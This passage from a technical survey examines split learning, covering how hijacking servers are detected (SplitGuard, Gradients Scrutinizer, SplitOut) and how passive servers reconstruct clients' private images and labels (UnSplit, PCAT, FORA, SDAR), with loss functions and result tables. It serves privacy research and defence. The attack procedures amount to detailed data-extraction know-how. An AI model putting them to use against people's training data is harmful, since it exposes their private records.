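Pasquini and colleagues thought FSHA would be hard to detect. The client has only part of the network, so it cannot measure the accuracy of the whole. In U-shaped split learning the client computes the loss itself, but the server can also train an ordinary classifier on the hijacked features and send its output to the client's last layers. The client then sees the loss fall while its first layers learn a different task. Federated learning avoids this problem because every client has the complete model and can test it on its own data.

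Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, tried an alternative in which the client trains a small classifier on its own features and suspects an attack if the classifier does badly. To make the test as easy as possible, they had the server train on random labels, which give the client model no useful direction. A linear classifier reached 92.1% accuracy on MNIST features from honest training and 91.5% on features from random-label training. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 28.3% and 28.9%. The test fails even in this case, and FSHA should be harder to detect this way because features that let a server rebuild an image must also contain most of what a classifier needs.

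### SplitGuard

SplitGuard uses the gradients instead of the features. The client occasionally sends a fake batch with random labels. An honest server that has begun to train a useful classifier will return unusual gradients for this batch, because the random labels contradict what the network has learned. Under FSHA, the loss doesn't depend on the labels, so randomizing them doesn't affect the gradients. The server must not be able to tell fake batches from regular ones.

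The client collects the gradients from fake batches in a set $F$ and the ordinary ones in a set $R$, which it divides at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. For any two sets, $\theta(A,B)$ is the angle between the sums of their gradients, and $d(A,B)$ is the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\alpha S)^{\beta},$$

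where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second product shows how much two sets of gradients differ by chance. Erdoğan and colleagues set $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$. If labels have no effect, $S$ is near 0 and the score is near 0.5. If the fake gradients point about one radian away from the ordinary ones and differ greatly in length, $S$ is close to 1 and the score is about 0.999.

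In honest training, the angle between fake and ordinary gradients was about 60° larger than the chance angle on MNIST, about 30° larger on Fashion-MNIST, and only about 10° larger on the two CIFAR datasets. The difference is smaller for harder tasks because the classifier has learned less, so random labels contradict less of what it has learned. For the same reason, the client ignores the first 20 to 100 batches.

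Erdoğan and colleagues tested several rules for turning scores into a decision. The "fast" rule raises an alarm if the latest score is below 0.9. Two others average the last 10 or 20 scores. The "voting" rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are below 0.9. They ran each rule on 100 hijacked and 100 honest runs, all limited to the first pass through the data. Fake batches made up about a tenth of the total.

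Every rule caught all the hijacked runs on all four datasets, but with 100 runs each, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The table gives the share of honest runs that set off a false alarm, followed by the average share of the first pass completed when the rule caught an attack.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% / 1.6% | 9% / 1.6% | 20% / 11% | 90% / 12% |
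| Average of 10 | 0% / 14% | 3% / 14% | 29% / 20% | 75% / 14% |
| Average of 20 | 0% / 24% | 1% / 24% | 21% / 33% | 45% / 26% |
| Voting | 0% / 55% | 0% / 55% | 2% / 70% | 11% / 65% |

False alarms are a serious problem despite the perfect detection rate. If one server in a hundred were dishonest, the voting rule on CIFAR-100 would raise about 11 false alarms for every real one. The fast rule is useless on that dataset because it flags nine out of ten honest servers as dishonest.

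Waiting for a more reliable decision also gives the attacker more time. FSHA obtained little more than noise against the fast rule. Its CIFAR reconstructions still lacked the originals' distinguishing features against the voting rule, but its MNIST and Fashion-MNIST reconstructions were more accurate. The voting rule takes about 516 batches to catch an attack on MNIST, about half of the 1,000 rounds in which Pasquini and colleagues obtained accurate digits.

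SplitGuard adds some computing time, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking 24.2 seconds instead of 19.7. The client discards its own updates from fake batches, but an honest server does not know which batches are fake and trains on them. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose*, object that this lowers the accuracy of the finished model. Erdoğan and colleagues measured no consistent loss. After three passes with completely random labels in the fake batches, accuracy was 63.3% instead of 64.2% on CIFAR-10, and 98.9% instead of 98.7% on MNIST.

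Fu and colleagues confirmed that SplitGuard stops ordinary FSHA in time on CIFAR-10. The attack produced images with an SSIM of about 0.66 when left to run, but only 0.09 when SplitGuard interrupted it, which is below He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. Researchers have also studied servers that adapt to evade such checks, and Fu and colleagues found that SplitGuard can be evaded.

### The Gradients Scrutinizer

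Fu and colleagues proposed Gradients Scrutinizer, a check that sends no fake data. It compares the gradients of private examples that have the same label with the gradients of examples that have different labels.

A classifier with softmax outputs shows why this should work. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$. If an untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, two examples of the same class have identical gradients, with a cosine similarity of 1, while two examples of different classes have a similarity of −1/9. The contrast weakens as the gradients travel back through the server's layers, and Fu and colleagues observed no negative similarities in the gradients that reach the client. But gradients were still more similar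 for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels.

Under FSHA, the backward pass starts from the discriminator's score. The derivative there is $-D$, which contains no label. Fu and colleagues conclude that the average gradient must be the same for every class, but this does not strictly follow. Pictures of ships resemble one another, so they may have similar features and gradients whatever the loss. FSHA removes the main cause of the difference between classes, but experiments are needed to determine whether the remaining difference is small enough to separate hijacked from honest training.

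The client makes three measurements. The gap $\Delta$ is the average cosine similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs. The fitting error $E$ shows how far the two averages stray from smooth curves over the course of training, since training against a discriminator tends to be less steady than training a classifier. The overlap $V$ compares the ranges of the two sets of similarities, after removing extreme values, and equals the length of the shared range divided by the length of the combined one. The detection score, with the constants that Fu and colleagues chose, is

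$$\mathrm{DS} = \sigma\big(6\,(\Delta^{0.8}\,\hat E\,\hat V - 0.8)\big), \qquad \hat E = -\ln(9E + e^{-3}), \qquad \hat V = -\ln(0.1V + e^{-1}).$$

A score below 0.49 counts as a sign of hijacking. A gap of zero gives a score of about 0.008. With perfectly smooth curves and no overlap, training passes if the gap is above 0.19, but a fitting error of 0.02 raises the required gap to 0.46. An honest server whose training is unusually unsteady could therefore fail the test even if its gradients clearly depend on the labels.

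Fu and colleagues set the constants on Fashion-MNIST and then tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The client began computing scores at the 50th round and based each decision on ten scores, so the earliest possible decision came at round 59. The Scrutinizer detected FSHA at that point on all four datasets, before the reconstructions showed anything meaningful. It also worked with SplitFed and two other ways of training many clients in parallel, and at all four split points that Pasquini and colleagues used.

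Small batches weaken the check because they contain few pairs with the same label. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 has about 200 such pairs, and a batch of 16 has about 12. Fu and colleagues saw no clear difference between batches of 32 and 64 on CIFAR-10, but with batches of 16 the similarities fluctuated more and detection became less reliable. A very uneven mix of classes had a similar effect on MNIST. More classes should also weaken the check, since a batch of 64 from 100 equally common classes has only about 20 same-label pairs. A task without classes, such as predicting a number, would need a different test.

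The evidence on false alarms is more limited than for SplitGuard. Erdoğan and colleagues counted SplitGuard's false alarms over 100 runs, while Fu and colleagues plot the scores of honest and hijacked training, which are far apart in most settings.

Both checks depend on thresholds and other settings that the client must choose in advance. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, replaced them with a standard outlier-detection method, applied to the gradients the server sends. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies this method as the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a data point is compared with its neighbours. The false-alarm rate was almost zero, provided that the client had a modest amount of computing power to spare. On four datasets, *SplitOut* detected FSHA well before the attack's reconstruction error levelled off.

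The experiments with these three checks show that FSHA's gradients differ clearly from those of honest training, though a client who watches only the loss won't notice the attack. These results contradict Shabbir and colleagues, who list FSHA among the attacks that evade detection without visible changes in the gradients.

### Hijacked and ordinary training compared

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* used the Gradients Scrutinizer to compare FSHA with FORA. In FORA, the server trains a shadow model of the client model from the features it receives, and sends back the correct gradients throughout. The test used CIFAR-10 and the second of four split points. Without any check, the two attacks reconstructed inputs almost equally well.

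With the Scrutinizer in place, FSHA's score fell below the threshold when the images the server had recovered were still poor. FORA's score looked like that of ordinary training because the gradients were the same.

The check began at round 450, to give the classifier time to learn. Fu and colleagues had already caught FSHA at round 59 in their experiments. The right starting point evidently depends on the network and the task, but a client who waits until round 450 gives a hijacking server more than seven times as many rounds. FSHA can reconstruct simple images such as MNIST digits within 1,000 rounds, so 450 rounds is a large part of the time it needs for them.

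*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also points out that FSHA ruins the classifier the client wanted. A server using FSHA therefore risks losing the client's cooperation even if nobody inspects its gradients, while a server using FORA delivers a working model.

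## UnSplit: reconstruction with no data from the client's domain

FSHA needs images that resemble the client's, and the client can detect it from the false gradients the server sends. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) describes an attack that a passive server can run without any images. The server needs to know the client model's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) but not its weights. It often knows the architecture, for instance when a researcher designs the network and invites hospitals to train it on their records.

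The server works only from the features it receives. It follows the protocol throughout, so the client has nothing to detect. The attack also applies to U-shaped split learning. The server can use the same attack on several clients who train in turn, because they all update the same weights.

In UnSplit, the server searches for the client's input while training a clone, a shadow model with the same architecture as the client's model. This gives the server a reconstruction of the input and a copy of the client's model, which could let it run the finished classifier without the client. UnSplit trains no inversion network, so each new image needs a new search.

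### Searching for the input and the weights together

Write $z$ for the features the server received, $\tilde\theta$ for the clone's weights and $\tilde x$ for the current estimate of the input. The attack runs as follows:

1. The server gives the clone random weights and chooses a starting image.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and takes gradient steps on the image to lower $\mathrm{MSE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(\tilde x), z) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde x)$.
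3. It keeps the image fixed and takes gradient steps on the weights to lower $\mathrm{MSE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(\tilde x), z)$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

Erdoğan and colleagues alternate because updating the image and the weights in the same step often worked badly. The total variation term is the smoothness penalty from He and colleagues' search with known weights. For each pixel $k$, with $d(k)$ the pixel below it and $r(k)$ the pixel to its right, Erdoğan and colleagues use

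$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{k} \sqrt{(x_{d(k)} - x_k)^2 + (x_{r(k)} - x_k)^2}.$$

It steers the search away from noisy images that happen to match the features. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for the first three split points and 1 for deeper ones.

### Different inputs that explain the same features

Suppose the client model is $f(x) = wx$ with $w = 2$, and the private record is $x = 3$. The server receives 6, which fits any pair of values whose product is 6, including $w = 1$ and $x = 6$. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the observations do not determine the unknowns. More records don't help, because each one adds an unknown along with its equation. If the private records are 3, 2 and −1, the server receives 6, 4 and −2, which also fit $w = 1$ and the records 6, 4 and −2.

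The answer then depends on the starting point. If the clone starts with $w = 1$ and the server solves each step completely, step 2 gives $x = 6$ and leaves nothing for step 3 to correct. Starting with $w = 2$ gives the correct answer, $x = 3$. The smoothness penalty cannot fix this. Total variation falls whenever an image loses contrast, so the penalty favours faint images and large weights regardless of the true image and weights.

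The same problem arises in a real network whenever the clone's weights can compensate for a change to the image. A first convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position. Except near the borders, it can compensate for a change in contrast or brightness, mixed-up colour channels, or a photographic negative, but not for randomly rearranged pixels, which no small filter could undo. The possible errors therefore mostly leave shapes intact, which is probably why a shallow network can yield a readable image.

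With a small client layer, there are also few other combinations of wrong weights and wrong images that fit the features. Eight filters of 3 × 3 weights have 80 parameters, including one offset each. Applied to a 28 × 28 digit, they can produce 6,272 features, far more than the 784 pixels and 80 parameters that the server has to find. A deeper client model usually has many more weights, and pooling reduces the number of features, so more wrong combinations can fit.

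### Results by depth

Erdoğan and colleagues tested small classifiers with several convolutional and fully connected layers. For each split depth, they attacked five sets of only ten images. The table gives the mean squared error against a trained client model, followed by the clone's accuracy on test images.

| Split depth | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 / 97% | 0.084 / 86% | 0.051 / 58% |
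| 2 | 0.076 / 96% | 0.197 / 84% | 0.065 / 54% |
| 3 | 0.065 / 94% | 0.177 / 81% | 0.084 / 55% |
| 4 | 0.124 / 76% | 0.119 / 66% | 0.096 / 44% |
| 5 | 0.095 / 65% | 0.167 / 12% | 0.111 / 47% |
| 6 | 0.098 / 63% | 0.152 / 16% | 0.089 / 19% |
| Original classifier's accuracy | 98% | 88% | 71% |

At depth 1, the clone was almost as accurate as the original on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This suggests that the search usually avoided the worst false solutions, since a clone fitted to negative images, for example, would produce the wrong features for ordinary test images. Accuracy is weaker evidence about contrast, because many classifiers give the same answer when all their features grow or shrink together.

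The reconstruction errors are less impressive. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image in the best shade has a mean squared error of about 0.095 on MNIST, 0.125 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.063 on CIFAR-10. UnSplit clearly beat that at the first three depths on MNIST, but only at depth 1 on the other two datasets. Some of the images may still have been readable, because even a sharp digit has an error of 0.09 if every pixel is too bright by 0.3, and the identification problem makes such mistakes likely.

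Depth 6 also seems to include only two convolutional layers. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) lists the same MNIST clone accuracies, 93.75% and 63.3%, for client models with one and two stages, each with a convolution, an activation function and pooling. This comparison assumes that both papers describe the same splits. The code released by Erdoğan and colleagues allows CIFAR-10 splits down to depth 8, but their experiments stop at 6 because later splits would leave the client with too much of the computation.

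Erdoğan and colleagues also attacked client models with random, untrained weights. The average error was higher for these models than for trained ones on all three datasets, at 0.097 against 0.084 on MNIST, 0.189 against 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.089 against 0.083 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that training makes a client model more vulnerable. But the trained model had the higher error in 5 of the 18 combinations of dataset and depth, and each combination used 50 images, so the small CIFAR-10 difference could easily be chance.

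The UnSplit paper compares its attack with those of He and colleagues, without giving any attacker a dataset. The search with known weights did better than UnSplit, and the query-free attack did worse. An attacker allowed to query the client model needed 12 to 42 queries to match UnSplit's PSNR at depth 1, and 70 to 76 at depth 4. Knowing the architecture therefore helped no more than a few dozen queries would, although a split-learning server cannot make any queries without breaking the protocol. On MNIST, UnSplit performed about as well as FSHA until FSHA had trained for around 1,000 rounds.

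UnSplit took between one and five minutes to reconstruct one input on a personal computer. At that speed, reconstructing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 one by one would take between 35 and 174 days.

### Tests on larger networks

UnSplit performed badly in later tests on larger networks. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, ran it against ResNet-20 and a version without its shortcut connections, with the client holding between 9 and 15 layers. They gave the server the correct architecture and kept UnSplit's original search settings of 1,000 rounds, each with 100 image steps and 100 weight steps. The reconstructed images were unrecognisable at every split they tested.

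On CIFAR-10, the error stayed between 0.066 and 0.068 at all four split points. The search started from a uniform mid-grey image, which has an error of about 0.064 on this dataset, so 200,000 gradient steps brought no improvement. The final errors are still lower than those Erdoğan and colleagues reported at depths 3 to 6. Pixel error alone evidently cannot show which set of images is more readable.

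Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the identification problem, meaning that matching features do not guarantee matching inputs. At their shallowest split, the server receives about a million feature values from a batch of 128 images and must recover about 420,000 unknown pixels and weights, so a simple shortage of data does not seem to be the cause. The search probably gets stuck, or finds a wrong combination of pixels and weights that fits the features well enough.

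Batch normalisation, which these networks use, adds to the difficulty. It rescales each channel of features using its mean and spread over the batch. If every image in the batch doubles in contrast, the first convolution's outputs double too, and the rescaling cancels the change almost exactly. Even a server that knows the weights can therefore learn very little about the overall contrast from the features.

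The attack also takes longer on larger networks. A single batch took between 4,213 and 6,930 seconds on half of an A100 processor, or roughly 33 to 54 seconds per image. Zhu and colleagues therefore attacked only the last batch of training.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested UnSplit on MobileNet with CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-18 with 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces. UnSplit almost completely failed even at the shallowest split points. On the faces, the PSNR was 9.26 dB at the first split point and 8.70 dB at the second, where the mean squared error was about 0.135. The SSIM never exceeded 0.171 on either dataset, well below He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. The clone also matched the client's network poorly. At the second split point, the cosine similarity between their features was only 0.200 on CIFAR-10 and 0.333 on CelebA, where 1 would mean that the features pointed in the same direction. The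 paper attributes the failure to the vast search space and an inefficient search.

These tests do not contradict the original results at depth 1, because they used larger networks, deeper splits and, in some cases, larger images. They also come from researchers presenting rival attacks, who had little reason to tune UnSplit for the new networks. But both groups found the same failure on standard architectures. Erdoğan and colleagues had concluded that plain split learning offers "no more than a false sense of security", but UnSplit's results support this only for small client models with very few layers.

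The other passive attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested use auxiliary data instead of knowledge of the architecture. Their paper left open whether any attack can work without either.

### Inferring labels from the last layer

UnSplit includes a separate attack that infers labels when clients keep them private by computing the output layer themselves. The server knows the possible labels and the vector $v$ that it sends to this layer. It creates a copy of the layer with random weights, computes the gradient that each possible label would produce, and chooses the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent.

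For a single layer with weights $W$ and softmax outputs, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,v^{\top},$$

where $p - y$ is again the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector of the true label. Suppose there are three classes, the true label is the second, and the client's layer predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then $p - y$ is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). If the server's copy gives each class a probability of one third, the squared distances for the three candidate labels are 2.45, 0.05 and 1.85, each multiplied by the squared length of $v$. The second label wins easily. The server could even skip the copy, because only the true label has a negative entry.

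Erdoğan and colleagues report perfect accuracy in inferring the labels, which the server can then use to train its own output layer and obtain a complete classifier. They admit that assuming the client's part has only one layer is simplistic, but consider it plausible for clients who want to minimize computation.

The attack also assumes that each gradient comes from one example, and that the server sees the gradient with respect to the client's weights. In ordinary U-shaped split learning, the client instead returns the gradient with respect to $v$, which is $W^{\top}(p - y)$. This mixes the entries of $p - y$ using weights the server does not know, so a random copy would be much less useful.

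A second layer on the client's side causes a similar problem, because the gradients then also depend on unknown weights and activations in the client's part of the model. Gao and Zhang report that with two layers, UnSplit's accuracy fell from 100% to 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten labels.

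## Shadow copies of a client model that cannot be queried

A passive server that has suitable images could train an inversion network on them instead of running UnSplit's search. Because it cannot query the client model $f$, it has to train on pairs $(\tilde f(a), a)$, where $a$ is one of its own images and $\tilde f$ is a shadow model. The network can decode the client's features only if $\tilde f$ and $f$ produce similar features for the same image, and the server cannot check this directly.

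### Training a shadow through the server's layers

The server holds the later layers $s$ of the network, which work properly only on features like the client's. He and colleagues exploited this in 2019 to attack split inference without queries. If $s$ assigns the right labels to the shadow's features, they reasoned, the shadow should behave like the client model. The server collects labelled images $(a_i, y_i)$ from the same domain, keeps $s$ fixed, and trains the shadow to minimise

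$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}\big(s(\tilde f(a_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It then runs the search with known weights on the shadow, so this attack trains no inversion network.

The table shows PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, for an attacker who has images from the same distribution as the classifier's training data but none of the training images themselves.

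| Split after | Client's architecture known | Architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 21.5 / 0.91 | 17.9 / 0.70 |
| MNIST, layer 2 | 9.3 / 0.47 | 8.0 / 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 21.5 / 0.91 | 13.1 / 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 11.5 / 0.17 | 11.3 / 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 6 | 12.0 / 0.01 | 11.5 / 0.08 |

The attack worked on small digits and at the first layer of the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, although at that layer it did much worse than the attacks that could query the client model. It failed at the later CIFAR-10 splits, even when the attacker knew the architecture.

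Giving the attacker the classifier's own training images did not reliably help. At the first layer of the MNIST model, PSNR fell from 21.5 to 17.6 dB. Better data should not make an attack worse, so the result may depend a good deal on which features a particular shadow model happens to learn.

### PCAT: a pseudo-client trained alongside the real one

In split learning, the server's layers change every round. Gao and Zhang found that this helps the attacker. In their pseudo-client attack (PCAT), the server trains a shadow, the pseudo-client, while the real training is going on. Each round runs as follows:

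1. The client sends the features and labels of a private batch.
2. The server picks images of its own with the same labels and runs them through the pseudo-client and its current layers.
3. It computes the classification loss on these images and uses it to update the pseudo-client only.
4. It updates its own layers from the client's batch and returns the correct gradient, as in honest training.

The client therefore sees ordinary training. The pseudo-client never trains on the client's features, only on the server's images and the server's layers.

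Gao and Zhang used MNIST to test whether training a pseudo-client alongside the real client improves its accuracy. The server had only one image of each digit. A network trained on those ten images alone classified 51.3% of test images correctly. A pseudo-client attached to the finished server layers reached 83.1%, and one trained alongside the real client reached 90.7%. One plausible reason is that the server's layers change during training, and each version responds to somewhat different aspects of the features, which leaves the pseudo-client less freedom to differ from the client. The earliest versions are too unstable to be useful. In another MNIST test, waiting until the 100th batch to start training the pseudo-client raised its accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%.

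PCAT needs little data for this purpose. With five images per digit, it reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on those images alone. With ten images per class, it reached 73.5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 13.6% for training alone. CIFAR-10 required more data, and PCAT reached 89.5% there with 250 images per class. Accuracy fell as the client's part of the model grew. For MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet, it dropped from 79.0% at the first of four split points to 68.6% at the last.

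These figures measure whether the server could run the finished classifier without the client. To reconstruct private images, the server trains an inversion network on the pseudo-client's features, then feeds it the client's features. It refines each reconstruction by adjusting the image until its pseudo-client features match those the client sent. This search has far less to determine than UnSplit's because it starts from a rough reconstruction and the pseudo-client's weights are already fixed. Gao and Zhang obtained visibly clearer images than UnSplit on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With the split after the first layer, they also reconstructed images of 3s and deer when the server had no images of either.

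In most of these experiments, the server's images came from the client's own training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, the paper that introduced FORA, objects that such access defeats the purpose of split learning. Gao and Zhang also tried separate CIFAR-10 images and images from ImageNet, and the pseudo-client's accuracy declined as the images became less like the client's. So PCAT can work without private records, but its headline figures come from experiments in which the server had some.

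### Equal predictions from different features

Zhu and colleagues tried this attack without label matching or a late start on ResNet-20, with the client holding 15 of the network's 20 layers. The shadow's classification loss on the server's images fell about as low as the real client's on the private ones. The inversion network rebuilt the server's images accurately from the shadow's features, but failed on the features the client sent.

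For example, suppose a private record consists of two independent standard normal variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The client model returns them unchanged, and the server's layers add them and choose the label by the sign of the sum. A shadow that returns $(x_1 + 5,\; x_2 - 5)$ gives the same sum as the client for every record, so its classification loss is identical. The inversion network trained on the shadow learns to subtract 5 from the first feature and add 5 to the second. When applied to the client's features, it gets both numbers wrong by 5. More training data would not help, because the shadow's loss is already as low as it can be.

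Gao and Zhang's measurements show signs of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a pseudo-client with the same structure as the client reached 88.9% accuracy, and the squared distance between its features and the client's was 0.0134. A simpler pseudo-client reached 87.5%, but its distance was about twice as large, at 0.0279. One built from residual blocks reached 85.0%, with a distance of 0.0511, nearly four times that of the matching structure.

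Knowing the client's architecture doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compares three smile-recognition networks trained with identical settings but different random starting weights. Heat maps of their intermediate features highlight different parts of the same face.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, because the shadow trains only on the server's data, which differ from the client's. In their experiments, however, both datasets came from the same collection and were the same size. Overfitting may well contribute, but the classification loss also leaves the features undetermined, so the server needs additional information, which the client's features provide.

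### FORA: matching the client's features

In FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), the server trains its shadow model to produce features that are hard to distinguish from the client's, without a classification loss. The attack needs neither labels nor the server's own layers, so it applies unchanged to U-shaped split learning.

One part of the training uses a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a set of features came from the client. The discriminator and the shadow train in turn to lower these losses:

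$$L_D = \log\big(1 - D(f(x))\big) + \log D(\tilde f(a)), \qquad L_{\text{disc}} = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(a))\big).$$

FORA uses FSHA's losses with the roles exchanged. FSHA trains the client model to imitate the server's encoder, whereas FORA trains the server's shadow model to imitate the client model, without altering the client's gradients.

The other part measures the distance between the two collections of features without training another network. It uses a kernel $k(u,v)$, a function that is large when $u$ and $v$ are alike, such as $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2}$. If $u$ and $u'$ are features of the shadow and $v$ and $v'$ are features of the client, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

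$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v).$$

The MMD compares the similarity within each collection of features to the similarity between the two collections. If all the shadow's features equal 0 and all the client's equal 2, the MMD is $1 + 1 - 2e^{-2}$, or about 1.73. Moving the shadow's features to 1 lowers it to about 0.79, and moving them to 2 lowers it to 0. FORA uses a weighted mixture of several kernels and trains the shadow to minimise the sum of $L_{\text{disc}}$ and the MMD.

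When split learning ends, the server trains an inversion network to reconstruct its own images from the shadow model's features. It then uses this network to decode the private features it saved from the end of training.

The experiments gave the server only images from other datasets. For a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 non-CIFAR-10 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA faces, it had 10,000 faces from FFHQ. The shadow model consisted of plain convolutional blocks, unlike either client model. PCAT, for comparison, received 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the CelebA ones. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

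| Split point | CIFAR-10, PCAT | CIFAR-10, FORA | CelebA, PCAT | CelebA, FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.10 / 0.853 | 25.87 / 0.926 | 13.45 / 0.333 | 17.72 / 0.485 |
| 2 | 17.29 / 0.642 | 22.19 / 0.830 | 12.05 / 0.316 | 17.11 / 0.476 |
| 3 | 13.18 / 0.291 | 18.93 / 0.622 | 11.63 / 0.164 | 14.19 / 0.191 |
| 4 | 11.08 / 0.121 | 10.45 / 0.030 | 10.60 / 0.092 | 13.00 / 0.192 |

At the second split point on CelebA, FORA reached 17.11 dB and PCAT 12.05 dB. Because decibels are logarithmic, this means FORA's squared error was less than a third of PCAT's. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports a 1.42-fold improvement, which is the ratio of the two decibel values. FORA's shadow also matched the client's features more closely at this split point, with a cosine similarity of 0.778, compared with 0.480 for PCAT.

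However, FORA failed completely at the deepest CIFAR-10 split, and at the two deeper CelebA splits its SSIM stayed below 0.2, under He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

Much of the trouble with faces came from the auxiliary data. When the server used 10,000 images from CelebA's own test set instead of FFHQ, PSNR at the second split point rose from 17.11 to 21.55 dB and SSIM from 0.476 to 0.777. The equivalent change for CIFAR-10 raised PSNR by only 0.6 dB. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face datasets differ in cropping and alignment. A shadow that matches the client's features on differently aligned faces has to compensate for the difference, and the inversion network then makes the same adjustment to private images that do not need it.

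Cutting the auxiliary set to a fifth, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CelebA, made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Removing whole groups of classes reduced their quality more. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR of the server's reconstructions fell from 22.2 to 20.4 dB without animals and to 18.4 dB without vehicles, though they still showed objects from the missing groups. Shadow models built from residual or densely connected blocks gave similar results to those built from plain blocks.

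### SDAR: adding the classification loss back

As with FSHA, matching the distribution of features does not guarantee that each image gets the right features. In the two-number example, a discriminator would reject the features $(x_1 + 5,\; x_2 - 5)$ because the client's features average zero. It would accept $(-x_1, -x_2)$, which has the same distribution as $(x_1, x_2)$. The classification loss rules out this shadow because reversing the signs reverses every label. The two tests therefore catch different mistakes, although a shadow that swaps the two numbers would still pass both.

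Zhu and colleagues combine the tests in SDAR, short for simulator decoding with adversarial regularization. Their shadow minimises

$$L_{\tilde f} = \mathrm{CE}\big(s(\tilde f(a)),\, y_a\big) - \lambda_1 \log D_1(\tilde f(a)),$$

where $y_a$ is the label of the server's image $a$, and the discriminator $D_1$ estimates the probability that features came from the client. As in PCAT, the server's layers $s$ stay fixed in this step and learn only from the client's data. FORA's discriminator loss shares the weak gradients of FSHA's original loss, but $-\log D_1$ still gives the shadow a strong gradient when the discriminator easily recognises its features.

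SDAR trains the inversion network $G$ at the same time, with a second discriminator:

$$L_G = \lVert G(\tilde f(a)) - a \rVert^2 - \lambda_2 \log D_2\big(G(f(x))\big).$$

$D_2$ learns to distinguish the server's real images from reconstructions of private ones. The server has no private originals to compare with the reconstructions, but it can check whether they look like natural images. The second term therefore lets the inversion network train directly on the client's features. Both extra terms have small weights, with $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$ in ordinary split learning. The inversion network and both discriminators also receive the labels, which the server knows in that setting.

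| Attack | What the shadow learns from | Labelled images needed | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, without queries | Classification through the finished later layers | Yes | Search |
| PCAT | Classification through the later layers as they train | Yes | Inversion network, then search |
| FORA | Client's features | No | Inversion network |
| SDAR | Classification and client's features | Yes | Inversion network with its own discriminator |

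### SDAR's results

Zhu and colleagues used the same two networks as in their UnSplit test, ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20, which is ResNet-20 without shortcut connections. The client held the first four to seven of nine blocks, which they call split levels 4 to 7. A deeper split would leave the client with more weights than the server. They divided each dataset equally between client and server, with no shared images, and ran every test five times for 20,000 rounds. The table gives the mean squared error on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

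| Split level | ResNet-20, PCAT | ResNet-20, SDAR | PlainNet-20, PCAT | PlainNet-20, SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 | 0.0341 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 | 0.0434 | 0.0217 |
| 6 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 | 0.0461 | 0.0260 |
| 7 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 | 0.0591 | 0.0350 |

At level 7 on ResNet-20, SDAR's error was 0.0212 (a PSNR of about 16.7 dB), 63% lower than PCAT's. SDAR still produced visibly good images, while PCAT did little better than a uniform grey image. PlainNet-20 was harder to invert than ResNet-20 at every level, probably because ResNet-20's shortcut connections carry details past layers that would otherwise discard them.

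The 63% reduction is also the largest at level 7. On three other datasets (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10), the reduction ranged from 31% to 55% across both networks. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of PCAT because its code was not public. Their version included label matching and the late start, but they do not mention PCAT's final search, which might have improved its images.

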